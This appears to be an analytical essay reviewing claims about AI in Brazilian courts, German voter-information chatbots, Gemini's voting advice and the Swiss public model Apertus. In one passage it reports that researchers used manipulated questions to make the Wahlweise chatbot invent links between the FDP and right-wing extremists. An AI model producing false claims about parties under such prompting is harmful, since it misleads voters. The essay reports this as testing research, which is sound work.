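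Another reform explains the national fall at least as well as AI does, which is a larger problem for the essay's argument. Brazilian governments sue people and companies for unpaid taxes, and millions of these suits were inactive for years. From late 2023, the Supreme Court and the CNJ had judges end suits for up to R$10,000 that had been inactive for more than a year, if the debtor had not been served or no property had been seized. They also required governments to try a cheaper form of debt collection before suing. Courts ended about 13 million tax cases between October 2023 and July 2025, and the number pending fell from 26.9 million to 17.8 million.

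That fall of 9.1 million is larger than the fall in the whole backlog. The total was about 84 million at the end of 2023 and about 79 million in 2025, according to the Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). The dates do not match exactly, but the backlog of all other cases appears to have grown by around four million while courts were adopting AI. It might have grown more without AI, but the national totals do not show that AI has let the courts catch up.

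### The Ceará evaluation

The best evidence that AI speeds up Brazilian courts comes from the north-eastern state of Ceará. In *Digital Tools Improve the Efficiency of Justice Services in Brazil* (2026), the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) reports its impact evaluation of more than 50,000 cases. Courts that used AI tools processed cases about 33% more efficiently than courts that did not. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a national trend, because both groups of courts worked in the same state under the same reforms.

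The bank provided $28 million of financing for the programme it evaluated, so it has an interest in a good result. Its summary does not define efficiency or explain how the evaluation allowed for differences between the two groups. Courts that adopt new software early may have more energetic judges or simpler cases, which would have made them faster even without it. Ceará also bought automation, new equipment and performance dashboards, and trained its staff. If the courts with AI also got more of this help, the 33% includes the effect of that help as well as the effect of AI.

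Across the state, cases completed per judge rose by 40%, from 1,164 in 2021 to 1,631 in 2025. The time from filing to sentence fell from over three years to 16 months, and user satisfaction rose from 56% to 74%. These gains are harder to attribute to AI because the comparison starts in a pandemic year, and productivity across all of Brazil's courts rose by about 20% in 2024 alone, when judges were clearing out old tax cases.

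A court system could separate an AI tool's effect from other factors by introducing it in stages and choosing at random which courts get it first. It should also track how often higher courts overturn the rulings, since a court can close cases quickly by deciding them badly.

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for most questions of federal law, had a similar chance to learn what AI contributes. In late 2024 it had 138,158 cases awaiting a first judgment. According to its management report, it introduced an AI tool, STJ Logos, and brought in a task force of temporary judges. Because it did both at about the same time, a smaller backlog would not show which of them worked.

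### Is more litigation good for democracy?

Sanders and Schneier write that lawyers also use AI to file cases, and that new cases have grown by nearly 40% in five years. They say this is "not necessarily a bad thing", citing the view that litigation, particularly against the government, is a form of civic participation.

The growth figure is plausible but depends on its starting point. A 40% rise to the 2024 total of 39.4 million implies a start of about 28 million. If the comparison begins in 2020, a pandemic year, some of the growth is a return to normal. Chatbots that can draft a lawsuit became widely available only at the end of 2022, so they can't explain the earlier growth. Growth also seems to have slowed, from 6.7% in 2024 to about 3% in 2025, while the tools were getting much better.

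Who files the lawsuits matters more for the authors' argument. In an older CNJ list reported by Itabira Online, the largest plaintiffs were the economy ministry, the Federal District, the banks Caixa and Bradesco, and federal prosecutors. Campos also names the state as one of the main litigants, especially when it sues to collect taxes and in disputes over pensions and welfare. Of these two kinds of case, only the pension and welfare disputes are civic participation, because a person who sues over a refused pension is holding the government to its own law.

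Consumers account for many of the other cases. Courthouse News' *In Brazil, a flood of consumer lawsuits* (2025) reports at least 7.2 million consumer cases, 72% more than in 2020, and describes a programmer who received about five unwanted sales calls a day from a phone company. For someone like that, a cheap lawsuit may be the only way to get a large company to respond. But Chambers' *The AI Arms Race in the Courts* describes companies answering automated claims with automated responses. If both sides only produce more documents, neither gains and the public pays for more court time.

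New cases fell by 5.6% in 2024 in the federal courts, which hear most claims against the federal government, but rose by 14.5% in the labour courts. The tax reform may account for some of the federal decline, so the drop does not refute the argument, but it does not support it either. Support would require evidence that more people are winning valid claims they could not have afforded to bring before. The courts' leaders emphasise the risk of abusive lawsuits instead. Fachin wants AI to help identify them, and the CNJ has been developing a system called Atalaia for this purpose. Such a system could protect the courts from mass-produced claims, but it could also flag poor people who have the same valid complaint and use the same template.

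### AI-drafted laws

Lawmakers face a smaller version of the same problem, because AI makes bills easier to write but someone still has to read them. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed that ChatGPT had written it only after it became law.

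The episode shows that a chatbot from 2023 could already write a usable ordinance on a narrow subject, and that the council had no procedure for asking who or what had drafted a bill. Councillors are supposed to judge the text whatever its source, and lobbyists and staff wrote bills for politicians long before chatbots did. Knowing the source still helps a reader decide what to check, such as hidden favours in a lobbyist's bill or invented legal references in a chatbot's.

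In the national Congress, the Chamber of Deputies uses a set of AI tools called Ulysses, which among other things helps sort citizens' comments on bills. As with Team Mirai's tools in Japan, politicians can still ignore what they read.

Sanders and Schneier hope AI will make legislators less dependent on lobbyists, which is plausible for drafting. A councillor with no legal staff can now get a decent first draft without asking an interested company. But lobbyists also offer campaign support and inside knowledge of an industry, which a chatbot doesn't supply. They can also use AI to produce more bills and amendments, much as Brazilian lawyers use it to produce more lawsuits. Researchers could test whether AI reduces legislators' dependence on lobbyists by checking whether those who use it introduce fewer bills that copy lobbyists' text.

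### Rosie and the problem of paying for scrutiny

In 2016, Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, one of the first well-known AI tools for checking on politicians. Rosie examined every expense claim by members of Congress and flagged suspicious ones, such as a $2,000 lunch. People audited the flagged claims before the project reported them on Twitter. Sanders and Schneier describe the project in their essay on Open Knowledge Brasil, the non-profit that adopted it in 2018.

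Rosie found suspicious claims faster than anyone could have by hand, but the authorities rarely acted on them. They did not respond in 80% of cases, and the project's leaders were disappointed that nobody was prosecuted. Public embarrassment worked better, and some politicians returned money. The shortage of people to read receipts was only part of the problem, because the authorities also lacked the will to enforce the rules.

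The project is now dormant, according to its developers. Its code has had no substantial update in about six years, and its dashboard is offline. Sanders and Schneier describe a field that depends on volunteers and small grants, though they do not identify one cause. Open Knowledge Brasil gave the project administrative and legal help but only $1,400. A later tool that profiled election candidates has not been updated since 2022. Donors find launches more exciting than long-term maintenance. Tools that read government data also stop working when the government changes a file format.

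Open Knowledge Brasil's main project is now Querido Diário ("Dear Diary"), which collects the official gazettes where local governments publish laws, contracts and appointments. It turns scattered PDF files into a searchable database covering 469 municipalities, home to a third of Brazil's population. More than 5,000 municipalities, mostly smaller ones, are still missing, and these may have the least local journalism to make up for it.

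The project has produced results that Rosie did not. After floods killed at least 160 people in the state of Rio Grande do Sul in 2024, the database helped journalists at The Intercept show that the chief inspector of a flood-protection contractor's work had later joined that contractor's leadership. An official investigation attributed the disaster to nature but found failures in the floodgates, pumps and dikes.

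Funding is still precarious. The organisation has shrunk from fifteen staff to eight, all part-time. It never received money directly from USAID, the American aid agency, but the agency's closure in 2025 left more groups competing for the same donors. A related service on climate policy now charges for an AI feature that sorts gazette entries by subject. Haydée Svab, the organisation's director, expects AI coding tools to let fewer and less specialised developers maintain the software. That should help with the problem that ended Rosie, but someone still has to pay for servers and check the results.

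The closest American parallel is AI Tip Sheets, a CalMatters tool that suggests stories to journalists. It searches a free database that the newsroom has been building since 2023, which includes committee remarks and social media posts. For example, it looks for politicians who change position on an issue around the time of a large donation.

As with Rosie, people decide whether to make an accusation, and their judgment matters even more for votes than for meal expenses. An expensive receipt is suspicious in itself, but a vote that matches a donation may have an innocent explanation, because donors often give to politicians who already agree with them and, among thousands of votes and donations, some will coincide by chance. CalMatters could show how useful the tips are by publishing how many led to a story and how many didn't hold up. Its clear advantage over Rosie's volunteers is a newsroom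 whose job is to follow up on tips.

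## Voter-information chatbots and the case for publicly run AI

Reporters check what CalMatters' AI finds before they publish it. The German chatbots in the *Guardian* essay answer voters directly, so an error goes uncorrected unless the voter notices it. The chatbots also have to improve on an official guide that millions of people already use.

### The Wahl-O-Mat

That guide, the Wahl-O-Mat, is a voting advice application, which compares a voter's views with the parties' stated positions. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education has released a version for every major state, federal and European election since 2002. According to Sanders and Schneier, 24 voters under 26 work with experts to draft 80 questions, which the agency puts to all registered parties and later narrows to 38. Each party agrees, disagrees or stays neutral, and can add a short justification. Voters respond to the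 same statements, give double weight to those they care about most, and choose which parties to compare. The tool ranks the parties by how close their answers are to the voter's.

Germans already have a popular source of reliable information about their parties in the Wahl-O-Mat, which people used 14.8 million times before the 2024 European election. But Germany lacks people to answer follow-up questions from voters who find one of the tool's 38 statements confusing or care about an issue the statements don't cover. The tool's users also tend to be young, educated and interested in politics. A chatbot could help answer those questions and reach other voters.

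### Chatbots that search party programmes

The AI company AIUI launched Wahlweise in 2024, before three state elections. Students at the Technical University of Munich followed with Wahl.chat a few weeks before the federal election of February 2025, and more than 150,000 people used it in its first four months. When a voter asks either chatbot a question, software searches the party programmes for relevant passages, and an LLM writes an answer from them. Wahlweise used Meta's Llama model. Wahl.chat used OpenAI's GPT-4, plus the AI search service Perplexity for current information from the web, and linked to its sources. The search can miss the right passage, and the LLM can write an answer that goes beyond what the passage supports.

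Shortly before the federal election, a team in Dortmund used the Wahl-O-Mat as an answer key to test chatbots (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*). They asked each chatbot where five parties stood on the Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements. They asked each question in two ways, once with "neutral" as an option and once asking only whether the party agreed, for a total of 380 questions per chatbot.

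Wahl.chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases. Usually it confused a definite position with a neutral one, but in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 answers, it gave the opposite of the party's position. For example, it inferred from the liberal FDP's emphasis on climate-friendly heating that the party would oppose new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, but the FDP had said in its Wahl-O-Mat answers that it wanted to allow them.

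Wahlweise's answers differed from the parties' in 54% of cases and depended heavily on the wording. It reported that the SPD, the chancellor's party at the time, had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine, although the party's programme explicitly supported it. Manipulated questions led Wahlweise to produce false claims, including invented links between the FDP and right-wing extremists. The researchers did not test Wahl.chat systematically for this weakness.

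The 25% and 54% figures probably overstate the errors. The chatbots worked mainly from party programmes, while the parties answered the Wahl-O-Mat separately. If a programme doesn't mention a subject, "no clear position" is a fair answer, but it counted as a deviation whenever the party had taken a side in the Wahl-O-Mat. For Wahlweise, the researchers also counted refusals as neutral answers. The 5.5% figure is more reliable because it includes only answers that were the opposite of the party's own.

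All these figures describe tools from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. A more lasting problem is that Wahl.chat's answers changed within days. When the researchers repeated some tests in the week of the election, they could not reproduce all their results or tell whether updates or chance explained the difference. A good test result two weeks before an election is therefore weak evidence of what voters will read on election day.

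### Asking Gemini how to vote

Voters can also ask a general-purpose chatbot which party to choose. In November, for *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election, based on their survey answers. Respondents had placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth, and had rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5.

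The researchers measured congruence, meaning how well a party *j* fits a voter's views, with this formula:

Congruence_j = −Σ w_i · |x_i − z_ij|

Here x_i is the voter's position on issue *i*, z_ij is the party's position and w_i is the importance of the issue to the voter. A perfect match scores zero, and a two-point disagreement on an issue of maximum importance lowers the score by ten points. The researchers took the parties' positions from a survey of political scientists, and their "expert model" recommends whichever party scores highest.

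Gemini agreed with the expert model for just under 70% of voters. Its recommendation fitted just over half of voters better than the party they had chosen, and about 12% of them worse ("just over 10%" in the paper's introduction). The average gain was larger among people the Wahl-O-Mat has trouble reaching. It was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

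The comparison with actual votes favours Gemini because the score counts only three issues, while real voters also consider other issues, the candidates and a party's chances of governing. Any competent matching tool would outscore them. The comparison with the expert model is fairer and shows a clear tilt. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of respondents, about 1.5 times as often as the expert model did, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with the expert model's 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to respondents the expert model had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the FDP.

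Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause. The AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or Gemini may classify the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do. Whatever the cause, a tilt toward one party is more dangerous than the same number of random errors, because random errors would partly cancel out across a large electorate.

A model's apparent politics may not predict which way its advice leans, so testers need to examine the advice itself. When Dormuth and colleagues asked three earlier LLMs for their opinions on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, the models' answers were, on average, a 79% match with the Greens' and a 28% match with the AfD's.

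Users seem to like such tools. For *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), Zhu, Hartland and colleagues had 331 people in Germany try a voting chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o before the 2024 European election, then interviewed ten of them. Participants found it informative and easy to understand, and some said it made them reflect on their views. Those with less education were more likely to feel informed. Many participants doubted its truthfulness and wanted to know its sources, but most said they would use a similar chatbot again.

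People can feel informed after reading a fluent but false answer. The participants were also unusual, since they leaned left and 88% had already used the Wahl-O-Mat. Zhu and colleagues cite better evidence for a more limited tool, a chatbot that explains difficult terms in a voting guide using answers written by people. It covers only some subjects, but it can't invent a party's position. In earlier studies, such chatbots increased users' political knowledge, especially among those who knew least.

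### Public AI, sovereign AI and shareholdings

Wahl.chat's developers could write its instructions and choose its sources, but OpenAI controlled the model. Schneier and Sanders propose public AI as a remedy for this kind of dependence. Public bodies would develop it under democratic control and supply it at cost, like a utility.

In June 2026 Schneier and Sanders called their policy proposal an "AI Public Option". Federal or state governments would set up public institutions to build and run models, and companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers. The name comes from American debates about a public health insurer that would compete with private ones.

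They distinguish public AI from sovereign AI, the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. A government can pay a technology company for domestic data centres and still have no say in how the models behave. In practice the labels overlap. The Swiss AI Initiative advertises Apertus, the authors' favourite example of public AI, as a model "for Sovereign AI".

The June essay responded to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the US government to take 50% of the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and put it in a sovereign wealth fund. The government would get half the seats on each board, and the public would share in the profits. Schneier and Nathan Sanders support both aims but object that a government that profits from AI companies has a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition. They point to Norway, where they say dependence on oil investments has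 held back climate policy. They would instead have the government share the wealth through taxes, such as one on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through public models.

Their objection about incentives is convincing, but their alternative gives up the power to block a dangerous decision, which a government could have with half the seats on a board. A public competitor can only offer customers another option, and that puts pressure on companies only if the public model is good enough for customers to switch. The argument therefore depends heavily on the quality of Apertus.

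### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Apertus*. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model trains. The developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, in more than 1,800 languages, using up to 4,096 specialised processors at once. They published the model, its code and its training data, so outsiders can inspect every stage.

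Schneier and Sanders estimate the computing cost at $36 million to $100 million. The lower figure covers six million processor hours for the final training run, at $6 an hour. The higher one covers ten million hours, including experiments, at $10 an hour. Both estimates apply commercial rates to a public supercomputer that Switzerland already had, and neither includes salaries. About 20 researchers worked mainly on the project for six months, and about 80 others contributed.

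The developers also tried to respect website owners' wishes. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs what they may collect. In January 2025, the team checked these files for the largest sites and applied any ban on AI crawlers to text that others had collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the multilingual data. If a site's file was unavailable, the team treated its text as usable.

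This is stricter than common practice, but the June essay overstates it by calling the training data "appropriately licensed". A website owner who has not opted out has not necessarily granted a licence, and the project does not pay the people whose writing it uses. Schneier and Sanders acknowledged the lack of payment in February, and warned that public models could fall further behind if only companies buy access to good material.

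The team also wrote a Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles on matters such as preventing harm, personal autonomy and human control. During training, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored Apertus's answers to controversial questions against the charter, and the team trained Apertus to favour high-scoring answers. Apertus is fully open, but its answers to such questions therefore depend partly on a corporate model whose training data Alibaba does not disclose.

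To check the charter, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents and analyzed answers from the roughly 140 who passed an attention test. Average agreement was 97.3% excluding neutral answers and about 91% including them. The questions were also easy to agree with, since few people oppose preventing harm. It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when preventing harm conflicts with respecting a user's autonomy. The survey shows that few respondents objected to the charter, which falls far short of the public writing it. The Swiss AI Initiative has promised a broader democratic process to revise the charter.

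### How far behind is it?

In November 2025 Sanders and Schneier said Apertus was "about where the large corporate giants were a year ago", which was too generous. Three months later they compared its benchmark scores with those of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, while GPT-5 scored more than 92%. An engineer quoted in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

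Version 1.5 of Apertus, released on 24 July 2026, can now accept images, reason before it answers, and take in four times as much text at once, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents and that journalists at Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its AI assistant in September, which gave Apertus's developers their first direct feedback from real-world use. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

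The test closest to voter information comes from the digital agency Liip (2026), which runs a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich from the city's web pages. In August, Liip compared a version using Apertus 1.5 with one using GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip scores faithfulness, or how closely an answer sticks to its sources, from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
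|---|---|---|
| Good answers, all user questions | 59% | 87% |
| Good answers, 25 questions put to both | 76% | 92% |
| Faithfulness, all user questions | 0.56 | 0.84 |

The versions compared differed in more than the model. The Apertus version used different search software and received half as much source text, partly because Apertus cost about four times as much per token. When it failed to name Zurich's mayor, the search had not found the name, and Apertus replied that it did not know. Even so, faithfulness matters most in a voter chatbot, and for now switching to Apertus would probably make one easier to inspect but less accurate.

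Schneier and Sanders reply that Apertus was not meant to be the most powerful model, and that a weaker one can still be useful. Ticino's translation service supports their view, and so, up to a point, does a comparison between the two German chatbots. The Dortmund researchers saw no continuous changes in Wahlweise, which ran on a model that anyone can download, while Wahl.chat's answers shifted. But Wahlweise was much less accurate, so a stable model is not necessarily reliable.

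Other public projects have faced the same trade-off. Singapore's SEA-LION, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages, began with small models trained from scratch but later adapted models from Google and Alibaba. It has since also built a version on Apertus. Spain's ALIA, trained for the country's official languages at a public supercomputing centre, was poorly received and needed an upgrade within a year.

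Most of the tools the authors praise still depend on companies. Like Wahl.chat, Brazil's MarIA reportedly runs on company models, and Team Mirai uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The risks differ because programmers can inspect AI-written code before anyone uses it, but no one can review each answer a chatbot gives to a voter.

### Public ownership and democratic control

Apertus only partly meets Schneier and Sanders's definition of public AI. Public institutions built it, but its developers deliberately kept it independent of politicians because they wanted to keep control of decisions about their project. Schneier and Sanders concede that it has less public oversight than people may expect of a water or electricity utility, and say that a full version of public AI would accept such oversight.

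It helps if politicians don't control a voter-information chatbot, since a government that could adjust the model could also change how it describes the opposition. The Wahl-O-Mat suggests a way to combine public funding with independence. A state agency runs it, but young voters help write the questions and the parties supply their own answers. A public chatbot could work from those answers and the parties' justifications, and tell voters when this material doesn't cover a question.

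The US government's list of 3,611 AI uses shows what an elected government may do with AI it controls. According to Schneier and Sanders, one office in the health department hired the data company Palantir to flag grant applications that did not fit the administration's ideology. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict misconduct by new inmates, which could put them in high-security confinement before they have broken any prison rule. The list also includes 70 uses of machine translation, which Schneier and Sanders consider valuable when no interpreter is available.

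They answer that officials could carry out any of these programmes responsibly, and that in the grants case the objection is mainly to the policy. This is partly right, but AI makes it easy to apply an ideological test to every application, which would otherwise take many willing officials. Their complaint about disclosure is stronger. Most disclosure entries are a sentence or a short paragraph, and the public generally has no say. Agencies must consult people only about "high impact" uses, a label they apply inconsistently.

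Schneier and Sanders propose safeguards that already exist elsewhere. A 2016 French law requires the government to tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, to open the algorithm to public records requests and to let people appeal to a human. Canada requires agencies to score the risks of such systems and publish impact assessments. Schneier and Sanders want American federal and state governments to adopt similar assessments, along with a public comment period. They also think Canada should require agencies to respond to comments before using AI for sensitive purposes.

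These rules would apply whether an agency used Apertus or a company's model, so they would be useful even if public AI never matches commercial models. They would not cover Wahl.chat or Gemini, because chatbots that advise voters don't make government decisions. Dormuth and colleagues want such tools to undergo rigorous certification, with scientific support like that behind the Wahl-O-Mat. Since Wahl.chat's answers changed within days, certifiers would have to keep testing the version voters use until the polls closed.
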